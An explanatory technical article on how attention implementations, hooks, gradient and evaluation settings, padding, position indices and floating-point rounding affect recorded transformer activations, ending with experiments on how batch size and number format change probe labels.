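PyTorch's attention function, SDPA, does not return the attention weights. Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa (#28802)* adds a tip to the documentation explaining that, when users request the weights, the library will print a warning and switch to the slower "eager" implementation, which builds the full array. All the implementations compute the same function in exact arithmetic, but they order the operations differently, so switching can change the numerical results. A contributor to the library, gante (2025), proposed dropping the warning during compilation because it stopped calls that requested attention weights from compiling on most models, but users would then get no notice of the switch.

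Setting `output_attentions=True` once had a more serious effect. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True (#30652)* corrected an error in Llama that affected batches of texts of equal length. Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo needed the same fix because their code copied the masking logic. The likely cause is that SDPA can apply the causal mask itself when a batch has no padding, so the library did not build a mask array. The eager implementation, which the library used to return attention weights, needs that array to stop tokens from attending to later ones. A researcher who requested the weights would have received those of a model that could attend to later tokens. The fix included tests that compare the outputs of the two implementations.

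A missing result is less harmful because it is easier to notice. After a rewrite in version 5 of the library, CLIP, a model that relates images to text, returned `None` instead of its attention weights. *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned (#43657)* restored them.

The current page about attention implementations does not mention the automatic switch, but it shows users how to choose an implementation with `set_attn_implementation`. Choosing "eager" before both the ordinary run and the recorded run removes any doubt about which implementation produced the attention weights. If the run being explained used a different implementation, the researcher can measure how far its logits differ from those of the eager run.

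Eager attention adds the mask to the attention scores, so the mask needs 0 at allowed positions and minus infinity at blocked ones. SDPA also accepts a mask of true and false values. Converting such a mask to ones and zeros when switching to eager attention leaves every position unblocked. With two equal scores, adding 1 and 0 gives attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a correct mask gives 1 and 0.

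Researchers who write their own attention function to save the attention weights also have to register a mask function under the same name. Otherwise, Hugging Face warns, the library passes no mask, and the model may lose both its causal and its padding mask.

### Named points, traces and schemas

Libraries for interpretability research hide much of this. TransformerLens places a named `Identity` module at each point of interest. `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns the logits with a dictionary of activations, so `cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]` is GPT-2's residual stream after the sixth layer. TransformerLens also names the attention queries, keys and weights, which partly solves the problem of operations that aren't modules. Saving every activation takes a lot of memory, so researchers can use a filter to save only the ones they need.

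Hook names depend on the version of TransformerLens. In the newer interface, the residual stream after layer 6 is named `blocks.5.hook_out`. The old name works only in compatibility mode, which can also restore the old weight processing. `run_with_hooks` removes its temporary hooks automatically. Hooks added with `add_hook` stay until someone removes them, and the ordinary removal command doesn't remove those marked as permanent, according to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*.

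These are still PyTorch hooks underneath, so the same rules apply to returned values and in-place edits. In the library's own example of activation patching, the hook returns a tensor straight from the cache of the first run. If a second hook at that point sets some entries to zero in place, it also changes them in the cache, and the next experiment that uses the cache starts from damaged data. Returning `target.clone()` from the patching hook avoids this.

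NNsight, the library used with NDIF's shared models, works by tracing. The researcher writes what looks like ordinary code inside a `with model.trace(...)` block. A line such as `h = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()` saves a layer's output, and assigning a new value to the output overwrites it. The original model code needs no named points, and one block can combine several reads and writes.

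A third library, pyvene, takes a schema that lists the layer, the component (such as the layer's output) and the type of operation for each intervention. The operation can simply be to collect the activation. pyvene then attaches the hooks. Researchers can save the schema and share it alongside the model.

The schema has an advantage for read-only work because a reviewer can check that every entry only collects values. With a hand-written hook, the reviewer has to read the function and know, for example, that `setdefault` returns a value. Tracing or a custom hook is more useful for experiments that don't fit the schema's list of components. None of the three gives access to values that a fused kernel doesn't make available.

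### Gradient tracking, evaluation mode and frozen parameters

`no_grad`, inference mode, evaluation mode and frozen parameters control different things, though people often treat them all as ways to make a model safe to read.

`no_grad` stops PyTorch from recording operations for gradients. In an ordinary pass, PyTorch keeps the inputs or results of some operations because it needs them to compute gradients. For example, the gradient of x² is 2x, so PyTorch has to keep x. In GPT-2, the attention weights for a text of 1,024 tokens take up about 600 megabytes across all 12 layers if the software builds them in full. An ordinary pass keeps them in case they are needed for gradients, while a no-gradient pass can discard each layer's attention weights once the layer has finished. Researchers use `no_grad` mainly to save this memory.

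The activations should be the same with or without gradient tracking, because the operations are the same. However, some software switches to a faster kernel when gradients aren't needed, which can change the results. PyTorch's built-in transformer encoder has such a fast path, which it uses only in evaluation mode.

Like `no_grad`, inference mode turns off gradient tracking, but it also turns off the version counters and the tracking of which tensors share memory, which saves a little more time. According to PyTorch's *inference_mode* page, later computations that need gradients can't use tensors created in this mode. Someone who records activations this way and then trains a probe on them in PyTorch is likely to get an error. Cloning the tensors outside inference mode prevents this.

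`model.eval()` puts the model in evaluation mode, which changes how certain modules behave but doesn't affect gradient tracking. Dropout, for example, sets random activations to zero in training mode and does nothing in evaluation mode. GPT-2's standard settings use a dropout rate of 10 per cent, so two passes over the same text in training mode give different activations. Unlike `no_grad`, which applies only within its block of code, evaluation mode lasts until someone calls `model.train()`.

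To freeze a parameter, a researcher sets its `requires_grad` flag to false, and PyTorch computes no gradient for it. Freezing applies only to parameters, so other numbers stored in the model can still change during a pass.

| Settings | Records operations for gradients | Dropout active | Batch-norm averages change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `no_grad` or inference mode, in training mode | No | Yes | Yes |
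| All parameters frozen, in training mode | Only if an input needs gradients | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation mode alone | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluation mode with `no_grad` | No | No | No |

### A no-gradient pass that changes the model

Batch normalisation shows why the last column matters. GPT-2 doesn't use it, but many image models do. In training mode, the module normalises each feature with the mean and variance of the current batch, while in evaluation mode it uses its running averages of both. Each training-mode pass updates the running mean by the rule given on the page for PyTorch's *BatchNorm1d*:

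new running mean = (1 − momentum) × old running mean + momentum × batch mean

The momentum is 0.1 by default. Suppose the running mean is 0 and a researcher passes a batch with the values 4 and 6, whose mean is 5, through the module. The model is in training mode and the pass runs under `no_grad`. The new running mean is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

`no_grad` does not stop the running mean from updating, because the update happens during the forward pass and uses no gradients. Freezing the parameters would not stop it either, because the running mean is a buffer, a stored number that training doesn't adjust through gradients.

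The running variance also changes. If it was 1, it becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The 2 is the batch's variance with n − 1 in the denominator, which the module uses to update the running variance. Without a learned scale or offset, an input of 6 in evaluation mode would have given 6 before the pass and would now give (6 − 0.5) / √1.1, or about 5.24. During the pass, the same input gave 1, because the module used the batch's mean of 5 and its variance of 1, computed with n in the denominator. The recorded activation is therefore wrong for a study of the deployed model, and the pass has also changed the model.

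After 10 such batches, the old running mean has a weight of only 35 per cent in the new one, and after 50 batches about half a per cent. A researcher who records 50 batches of a single kind of image in training mode therefore almost completely replaces the averages from training.

The damage is much smaller if the momentum is `None`, because the module then takes a plain average over all batches so far. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* shows that it does this with a counter that goes up by one in each training-mode pass. If the model has already processed 9,999 batches, a new batch with a mean of 5 moves a running mean of 0 by 5/10,000, or 0.0005.

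A forum user encountered the default behavior with DenseNet-121, an image classifier. In *Model shows different predictions after training without weight update*, the user reported that one class's score for the same all-zero image changed from −0.33 to −0.58. The user had already ruled out dropout, and a reply attributed the change to the running averages.

Calling `model.eval()` before recording stops batch normalization layers from updating their running averages. However, a layer with `track_running_stats=False` keeps no running averages and uses the current batch's statistics even in evaluation mode. Its stored state stays the same, but the activation recorded for an image depends on which other images were in the batch.

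### Gradients without training

Some read-only methods need gradients. Gradient-based attribution methods, such as attribution patching, estimate how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. They can't use `no_grad` for the part of the pass they differentiate. They need not change any weights, though they may look like training.

If a logit equals w × a, with a weight w of 2 and an activation a of 4, its gradient with respect to a is 2, so raising a to 5 should raise the logit by 2. PyTorch can also compute the gradient with respect to w, which is 4. By default, the `backward` command stores this gradient in the weight's separate `.grad` field and leaves w at 2. The weight changes only if an optimiser, the part of a training program that updates weights, uses that field. An optimiser that lowers the logit with a step size of 0.1 would set w to 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6, but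 an attribution study has no optimiser, so w stays at 2.

The `.grad` fields stay filled, however, and PyTorch adds new gradients to whatever they already contain. If someone continues to train the same model object without clearing the fields first, the attribution gradients go into the next weight update. Researchers can avoid this by calling `torch.autograd.grad`, which returns the requested gradients without filling the fields. They can also freeze all parameters and switch on gradient tracking for the activation alone. PyTorch then records only the operations that depend on that activation, which also saves memory.

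For gradient calculations, the recording hook has to save the original activation tensor. Line 8 of the GPT-2 example saves a detached copy, and PyTorch can't compute a gradient for that copy because `detach` has cut its link to the logits. If the researcher also wants the activation's value, the hook has to save a detached copy as well.

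## What arithmetic predicts about batches, padding and caches

A correctly written hook records what the model computes, which can depend on how the researcher batched, padded and cached the text. In exact arithmetic, these choices should not affect an ordinary transformer's activations, provided the mask and position indices are right. But computers round, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers, and these choices can change that order.

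### Exact arithmetic

Take the batch of two texts with five positions each. Before a matrix multiplication, the software stacks all ten residual stream vectors as the rows of one array. If a is one of these rows and W is the weight matrix, then entry n of the output row is

yₙ = a₁W₁ₙ + a₂W₂ₙ + … + a₇₆₈W₇₆₈ₙ.

No other row appears in this sum. Layer normalisation and the MLP's activation function also work on one row at a time, and attention combines only rows from the same text. A text's embeddings don't depend on the other texts in the batch, so its layer 1 output doesn't either, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the logits.

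Padding is different because it sits in the same text as the real tokens, and only the attention mask keeps it out. Let sⱼ be the attention score for position j, and let mⱼ be 1 if the mask allows that position and 0 if it blocks it. The attention weight is then

wⱼ = mⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ mₖ exp(sₖ).

Adding minus infinity to a blocked score has the same effect, because exp(−∞) is 0.

Suppose that in "Time flies fast", the token "fast" has attention scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.61 for the three tokens. The exponentials are 1, 2 and 5, so the weights are 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. If the first entries of the three value vectors are 8, 4 and 16, the head's output starts with 1 + 1 + 10 = 12. If a padding token with a score of 2.08 is added, its exponential is 8. Without a mask, the denominator would be 16, the real tokens would contribute only 6, and the padding token's value would get half the weight. With the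 mask, the padding adds zero to the numerator and the denominator, so the output still starts with 12.

An attention weight of zero removes a value only if the value is finite. In a left-padded text, the first position is padding, and the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. If the padding mask blocks that too, the softmax computes 0/0, which gives NaN. In the next layer, attention multiplies this value by zero for the real tokens, but zero times NaN is still NaN, so the error spreads to them. Masking with a large negative number instead of minus infinity avoids this by giving the padding position meaningless but finite values.

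The same reasoning applies to a key-value cache, because the causal mask sets mⱼ to 0 for every later token. In a model such as BERT, which has no causal mask, each new token would change the activations at all earlier positions, so the stored keys and values would be out of date.

### Position indices

Kasa and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens when the same text has different amounts of padding on its left. The logits stay the same in exact arithmetic if five conditions hold:

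1. Every part of the computation that uses positions gives the same result when all indices shift by the same amount.
2. The mask keeps padding out of attention and out of any averaging over positions.
3. The software reads the result from the same real token at both widths.
4. Cached and new tokens use the same numbering.
5. Nothing else in the model depends on which column a token is in.

The proof works through the model layer by layer, so it also covers the residual stream at the real tokens, which is what most researchers record.

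GPT-2 can fail the condition on shifted indices. Suppose a text has three real tokens. The table shows their position indices under three rules.

| How the software assigns indices | Padded to width 5 | Padded to width 8 |
|---|---|---|
| By column, padding on the left | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| By column, padding on the right | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| By counting real tokens, padding on either side | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

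The software can number the real tokens by taking a running total of the attention mask and subtracting 1. For a left-padded text with mask 0 0 1 1 1, the running total is 0 0 1 2 3, so the real tokens get positions 0, 1 and 2.

GPT-2 uses learned absolute position embeddings, with a separate vector p(i) for each index i. If e is the embedding of the first real token and positions are numbered by column, the token's initial vector is e + p(2) at width 5 and e + p(5) at width 8. The attention mask can't correct this, because the changed vectors belong to real tokens. The two runs might still produce the same output, but they aren't guaranteed to.

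Many newer models use relative positions, which depend only on the distance between tokens. The most common kind, rotary embeddings, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's index. Suppose one pair rotates by 10 degrees per position. At width 5, the first and third tokens have indices 2 and 4, so their arrows rotate by 20 and 40 degrees. At width 8, they rotate by 50 and 70 degrees. The difference is 20 degrees both times, and the dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so the attention score doesn't change. ALiBi, another relative method, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, which is 2 at both widths.

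However, the rotated queries and keys do change with the width. A researcher who records keys after the rotation, for example by reading them from a typical key-value cache, will get different numbers for the same text even though the model's output is the same. Recording them before the rotation avoids this.

Relative positions are also wrong if the numbering changes partway through a text. Suppose a model with rotary embeddings has cached three tokens at indices 2, 3 and 4. The next token should get index 5. If the generation code counts only the three real tokens and assigns index 3, the new token's position relative to the last cached one is −1 instead of 1, as if it came before the token it follows.

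Kasa and colleagues point out that the effect of shifting all the indices need not cancel in a model that uses the original transformer's sine and cosine position vectors. The shift changes these vectors in a regular way, but the model then adds them to the embeddings and multiplies the sum by learned matrices.

### Models in which neighbours matter

A text's activations can depend on the other texts in its batch even in exact arithmetic, for example with batch normalisation in training mode or some forms of quantisation.

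Quantisation stores activations as small integers to save time and memory. An 8-bit version might divide each activation by a scale s, round the result to an integer between −127 and 127, and later multiply by s to recover an approximate value. If the software sets s from the largest activation in the batch, another input in that batch can change s and therefore the recovered values. Suppose the largest activation is 12.7, so s is 0.1. An activation of 0.7 becomes the integer 7, which converts back to 0.7. If a different input in the batch raises the largest activation to 38.1, s becomes 0.3. Dividing 0.7 by 0.3 gives about 2.33, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.6.

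An activation that is a multiple of both scales, such as 0.6, does not change. Fixing the scale in advance, or computing it separately for each token, removes the dependence on neighbours.

In mixture-of-experts models, a text's activations can also depend on the other texts in its batch, because some implementations limit how many tokens each expert (one of the MLPs the model selects from) can process per batch. Suppose the limit is two and three tokens select the same expert. The third token skips the expert, and its residual stream continues without that expert's contribution. If the first two tokens came from another text, the expert might have processed the third token had it been batched with a different text. Padding tokens can also count towards the limit, unless the software excludes them. Implementations without a limit don't have this problem.

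These cases complicate the distinction between structural and numerical changes. Kasa and colleagues class quantisation as numerical because it leaves the token numbers, mask and position indices unchanged. But the neighbour in the example would still affect the result if the rest of the model ran at higher precision, because the method itself rounds to multiples of s.

### Rounding and number formats

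Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation in which the mantissa holds the digits and the exponent sets the scale. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three common formats. Of the two that use 16 bits, float16 has 10 mantissa bits, while bfloat16 has 7 but can represent much larger numbers.

| Format | Stored mantissa bits | Gap between numbers just above 1 | Gap just above 256 | Largest number |
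|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. The sum 256 + 1 lies exactly halfway between them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Therefore

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256,

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258.

Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means the grouping of the numbers affects the result. Both sums give 258 in float16 and float32, but those formats have the same problem at a smaller scale. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives a float32 result that differs in the last bits from adding 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1.

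The bfloat16 example shows the principle but not the typical size of the error. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), graphics processors usually add the products of 16-bit numbers in float32. Some newer processors may round a few intermediate totals to 16 bits for speed, and PyTorch allows this for bfloat16 by default.

Even when the processor keeps the total in float32, it normally has to round the result to bfloat16 before storing it for the next operation. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, had to include this step in a program that reproduces the processor's results exactly. Rounding usually hides small differences but occasionally enlarges them. Suppose two orders of addition give float32 totals of 256.99997 and 257.00003. The first rounds to 256 and the second to 258, so a difference of 0.00006 becomes a difference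 of 2.

If totals are spread evenly between 256 and 258, two that differ by 0.00006 would fall on opposite sides of the halfway point, and so round differently, about once in 33,000 cases. GPT-2 Small's modules add 24 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to the residual stream for each token. If each number had the same chance of rounding differently, about one would change for every two tokens, and every later layer would receive slightly different inputs.

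### How the batch changes the order of addition

Each output of a GPT-2 matrix multiplication is a sum of products of entries from one row and one column, whatever the batch size. But the software uses different kernels for arrays of different shapes, and these may add the products in a different order.

During prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the padded length, as Cankaya explains. In each decoding pass, it is only the batch size, because each text contributes one new token. A batch of 32 prompts with 100 tokens each therefore has 3,200 rows in prefill and 32 in each decoding pass.

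An output with few rows may not provide enough work for all of a processor's cores. Kernels usually divide the output into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to one core, which computes all the sums in it. The Thinking Machines article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of an output with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Dividing it into tiles of 128 by 128 produces 64 tiles, but an A100 processor has 108 cores, so 44 would be idle. To use more of them, the software can select a split-K kernel, which splits every sum into parts, computes the parts on different cores and adds up the results. With 2,048 rows, there would be 128 tiles, enough to use every core without splitting the sums.

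Suppose the products are 256, 1, 1 and 1, and the processor rounds each total to bfloat16. Adding them one at a time, in that order, gives 256. Adding each half first gives (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258. The exact sum is 259, which neither method gives.

*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the order of addition as a tree, with the original numbers as leaves and an addition at each join. Two kernels that use the same tree and round in the same places give results that match bit for bit. For matrix multiplication, the tree depends mainly on where the kernel splits the sums and how many products the hardware adds in one instruction. The size of the output tiles doesn't matter by itself, because a tile only determines which core computes a sum. A larger batch can therefore change the tile size without changing any text's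 results.

The batch size can also change which hardware instructions run. Thinking Machines explains that an instruction designed for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so software may select a smaller one. For a single row, the fastest kernels often don't use the processor's matrix units.

Predicting when a change of batch size will change the order of addition is hard because NVIDIA's widely used matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed-source. Yang and colleagues worked out its order by testing it with chosen inputs. In one test, each sum had 576 products, nearly all zero. They put a tiny number r at the start and the pair +1,024 and −1,024 further along. If r and the pair were in the same part of the sum, r was lost when the processor added 1,024 to it, and the result was zero. If the whole pair was in a later part, it cancelled before r joined the total, so r remained. As they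 moved the pair along, r first remained in the result when the pair started at position 192, counting from 0. It was lost again at position 383, where the pair lay across a boundary. The library had therefore split the sum into three parts of 192 products each.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, similarly states that cuBLAS cannot provide batch invariance. The model's developers stopped using split-K in most cases, although this may reduce speed.

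The order of additions can depend on the batch shape and still be the same on every run. Thinking Machines repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits every time. Its article argues that the forward pass of a typical language model does not add contributions in whatever order parallel threads finish, which is the usual explanation for changing results. Cankaya found an exception in a kernel for some integer-quantised models. In the usual case, a researcher who runs the same batch twice and gets the same activations has shown that the pass is repeatable, but not that it is batch invariant. If the batch shape stays the same, the content of the neighbouring texts should not affect the results, and it never did in Cankaya's tests.

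### Rounding with padding and caches

Rounding can also make correctly masked padding affect the result. Adding zero doesn't change a number, but it can change how the other numbers are grouped. Suppose attention adds 256, 1 and 1 with a kernel that first adds neighbouring columns in pairs, rounding each total to bfloat16. With one zero on the right, it computes (256 + 1) + (1 + 0) = 256. With the zero on the left, it computes (0 + 256) + (1 + 1) = 258. Extra padding also adds rows to the array, so the software may select a different matrix multiplication kernel.

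A cache can have a similar effect by changing how an attention kernel groups its sums. Thinking Machines describes a text with 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, which the kernel processes in blocks of 32. If the kernel handles the cached tokens separately, it needs three blocks for them and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks. The attention weights are the same in both cases in exact arithmetic.

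Long texts create another difference during decoding. Each text has only one new query, so the software may divide the text's keys and values among several cores to keep the processor busy. If it divides 1,000 keys among four cores, each gets 250. If the number of cores per text changes, so do the boundaries between the parts. Thinking Machines fixes the size of each part, for example at 256, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232. The boundaries stay in the same places however many queries the kernel processes at once.

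### When a difference can change a label

A small numerical difference changes a predicted label only if two labels were close to begin with. Kasa and colleagues make this precise by comparing the margin with the total variation between the two runs' probabilities. If p and q are the probability vectors from the two runs, their total variation is

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Probabilities always sum to 1, so whatever some labels lose, others must gain. The total loss and the total gain are both equal to TV, which is why the formula contains a factor of one half. The winning label can therefore lose at most TV, and any other label can gain at most TV. In the worst case, the gap between them shrinks by 2 × TV. If m is the winner's margin in the first run, a label change requires

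m ≤ 2 × TV.

Suppose the first run gives three labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06, so the margin is 0.06. If the second run gives 0.46, 0.48 and 0.06, the total variation is 0.04 and the predicted label changes. This is consistent with the condition, because the margin is less than 0.08, twice the total variation. If the second run instead gives 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06, the total variation is also 0.04 but the label stays the same, so a small margin allows a change without guaranteeing one. With a margin of 0.10, a total variation of 0.04 could not change the label.

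The same reasoning works for logits. If no logit changes by more than ε, the label can change only when the gap between the top two logits is at most 2ε. The 2ε limit can be larger than necessary, because adding 5 to every logit makes ε equal to 5 without changing any probability. Replacing 2ε with the difference between the largest and smallest signed changes gives a tighter limit, which is zero in this example.

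The change in a linear probe's score is similarly limited. If the score is w·h + b and the activation changes by Δh, the score changes by w·Δh, which is at most the length of w times the length of Δh in size. If those lengths are 2 and 0.05, the score can move by at most 0.1, so only predictions with scores between −0.1 and 0.1 can change.

Small errors can accumulate in classifiers that add up many scores. A fully generative classifier estimates how probable the whole text is under each label and selects the label with the highest total log-probability. If the text has 100 tokens and each token's log-probability changes by at most 0.01, each label's total can change by up to 1, so the gap between two labels can change by up to 2. With the same error per score, the gap can change by at most 0.02 in a classifier that uses scores from a single position.

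Two text-generation runs that always select the token with the highest logit produce the same text if, at every step, the gap between the top two logits is more than twice the largest change in any logit from one run to the other. Once the runs select different tokens, later steps receive different inputs, so the change is structural.

### What the proofs leave open

The margin condition also holds for structural changes, because its derivation doesn't depend on why the probabilities changed. But a structural change can move the probabilities a long way, so a wide margin offers less protection. Using the condition to predict label changes also requires some limit on the total variation, and measuring that directly means running the model with and without the change. Kasa and colleagues checked 375 label changes caused by reduced precision, and all of them met the condition. As they acknowledge,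 this isn't evidence that the condition predicts well, because the proof shows that every label change must meet it.

They also derive a limit on how differences spread through a model with L layers. Let d₀ be the difference between the inputs to the first layer in the two runs, and let εₗ be the largest difference that layer l can introduce when both versions receive the same input. Let Kₗ be the largest factor by which that layer can multiply an existing difference. The final difference is at most

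d₀K₁K₂…K_L + Σₗ εₗKₗ₊₁…K_L.

For a purely numerical change, d₀ is 0 and only the second term remains. With left padding and learned absolute positions, d₀ is usually above 0, so the model can give different results even without rounding.

The limit is a poor guide to how large the final difference will be. Over GPT-2's 12 layers, an initial difference could grow 4,096-fold if each layer can double it, or shrink to less than a thousandth of its size if each layer halves it. These factors also describe the worst case, whereas on real texts some differences cancel and others change parts of the activation that later layers don't use. Researchers have to run the model under both settings to find out how often labels change or how far a recorded activation moves.

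## Experiments on batch size and numerical precision

To measure how much batch size and number format matter on real texts, Khatri ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts, in float32, bfloat16 and float16. The texts were 10,662 sentences from film reviews, 5,159 text messages and 817 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark. The probes classified the review sentences as positive or negative and the messages as spam or ordinary. Khatri used the questions only to compare activations.

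Khatri padded every text on the left to 128 tokens, so each prompt's input, including its padding, was the same at every batch size. Each model then generated 20 tokens by greedy decoding, always choosing the token with the highest logit. At the last prompt token and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens, Khatri recorded the residual stream after the third layer and at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the model's depth.

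For each combination of model, task, format, depth and position, Khatri trained a logistic regression probe and two small neural network probes, with one and three hidden layers, on activations from batches of 4. This produced 864 probes. Gemma's activations overflowed in float16, so Khatri discarded the 96 probes that depended on them, which left 768. Khatri then tested each probe, without retraining, on activations from the other batch sizes and formats.

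### How far the activations moved

If a and b are the vectors for the same text, layer and position in two runs, their relative distance is the length of a − b divided by the length of a. For example, if a is (3, 4) and b is (3.03, 4.04), a − b has length 0.05 and a has length 5, so the relative distance is 0.01. The table gives the medians that Khatri found at the last prompt token.

| What changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
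|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 | overflow |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.0049 |
| Format, float32 to bfloat16 | 0.010 | 0.0085 | 0.0044 |

In Llama and Qwen, changing the batch size moved the activations nearly eight times as far in bfloat16 as in float16. This is expected, because bfloat16 numbers are spaced eight times as far apart. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the same factor in the logits of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. They ran each text alone and in a batch of 32 and measured how much the gap between the top two logits changed. In 99.9 per cent of cases, the change was at most 0.375 in bfloat16 and 0.047 in float16.

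For Gemma, changing the batch size within bfloat16 moved the activations about 11 per cent further than switching from float32 to bfloat16. This can happen because two bfloat16 runs each have their own rounding errors, while a float32 run has almost none. If the errors in the two bfloat16 runs were independent and equally large, the distance between those runs would be about 1.4 (√2) times the distance from either one to the float32 run. The actual ratio of 1.1 suggests that the two runs share some of their errors.

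Llama and Qwen show a similar pattern, but their float32 weights did not fit on the L4 graphics processor that Khatri used for the other runs. Khatri ran them on an A100 instead, so for these two models the comparison between formats also involves a change of hardware. Only one model was compared on the same hardware, and the margin is small. Still, a researcher who keeps bfloat16 but changes the batch size can't assume that the activations will be closer to the original recording than those from a float32 run.

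The zeros for float32 don't guarantee batch invariance elsewhere. Llama and Qwen ran on the A100 and Gemma on the L4, so either the model or the processor could explain why Gemma's activations changed slightly. Text length matters too. With texts of 512 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no change in bfloat16 for batches of 8, 16 or 32. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 again changed nothing, but a batch of 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at 54 per cent of positions. Tests on only the longer texts would have made the model look batch invariant. Khatri's texts all had the same padded length, so we can't tell from the study how much its results depend on that length.

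Activations computed at batch sizes 4 and 16 were about as far apart as those at 4 and 8 or at 8 and 16, so larger batches did not push the activations steadily in one direction. Depth had little effect on the relative distances, which were only about 1.6 times as large in the deeper layers as after the third layer.

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, where they found that the error in Qwen3 14B grew exponentially with depth. They compared low-precision runs with a float32 run that processed the same tokens. The two findings could both be correct, because they measured mean squared error, which also grows when the activations get larger. If the residual stream grows from a length of 10 to a length of 1,000 and the error is always 1 per cent of that length, the error grows from 0.1 to 10 and its square from 0.01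 to 100, while the relative distance stays at 0.01. Khatri standardised the activations before giving them to the probes, so relative distance is the better guide to what those probes receive.

### How often a probe's label changed

The flip rate is the share of examples whose predicted label differs between two runs. Khatri measured it for final-layer probes trained on float32 activations, over 174 pairs of runs that differed in batch size, format or both. The table separates texts where both runs generated the same tokens from texts where the tokens differed.

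| Position the probe reads | Flip rate, all texts | Same generated tokens | Different generated tokens | Average change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the prompt, where both runs always process the same text, only 0.076 per cent of labels changed. At token 20, 2.8 per cent changed. About 96 per cent of the changes at token 20 came from texts on which the two runs had generated different tokens, although those texts made up only about a fifth of the comparisons.

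The flip rate for these texts rises from 3.75 per cent at token 5 to 12.87 per cent at token 20. This may be simply because only a third of the diverging pairs differed by token 5, rather than because differences in the text do more damage later on. If the other two-thirds flipped as rarely as texts with matching tokens, the pairs that had already diverged must have flipped about 11 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate at token 20.

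The number format matters mainly because it determines how often the text changes. Varying only the batch size changed the token at position 20 in 25 per cent of texts in bfloat16, 3.6 per cent in float16 and none in float32. At that position, 3.6 per cent of probe labels flipped in bfloat16 and 0.63 per cent in float16. Among texts that had changed, between 12.5 and 15.8 per cent of probe labels flipped, whatever caused the change.

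In float32, changing the batch size flipped no label in 201,960 evaluations. That count overstates the evidence, because it comes from only 1,870 test texts, each counted for three models, three pairs of batch sizes, three probes and four positions. Some of the zero-flip results were also guaranteed, because a probe must give identical labels when two runs give identical activations, as they nearly always did for Llama and Qwen at the prompt.

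The small flip rate on texts with matching tokens may be partly due to undetected differences in the text. Khatri could compare tokens at only four positions, so two runs could differ at, say, token 7 and still count as matching.

### What accuracy hides

Suppose a probe labels 1,000 messages and gets 900 right. In a second run, it gets 14 of those 900 wrong but corrects 12 of its earlier mistakes. Its accuracy falls only from 90.0 to 89.8 per cent, although 26 labels have changed.

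In Khatri's study, 6,671 labels changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other at token 20, so most of the effect on accuracy cancelled out. The share of labels that changed was about twice the average change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times that change at token 20. In 1,392 tests at the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 film-review sentences in the test set.

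Researchers who report that a property is easy to read from a layer can mostly ignore these flips, because the probe's accuracy and its ranking of the examples barely change. But if they study particular examples, such as the messages a probe gets wrong, a few of those errors may disappear under another batch size.

Accuracy misses even more changes in a model's answers when there are more than two possible answers, because one wrong answer can replace another. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, give an example from LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Asked what is likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore, the model chose frequent hurricanes when it ran with 8-bit integers, but cold temperatures in both 16-bit formats. The correct answer was heavier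 rainfall, so the model scored zero on the question every time.

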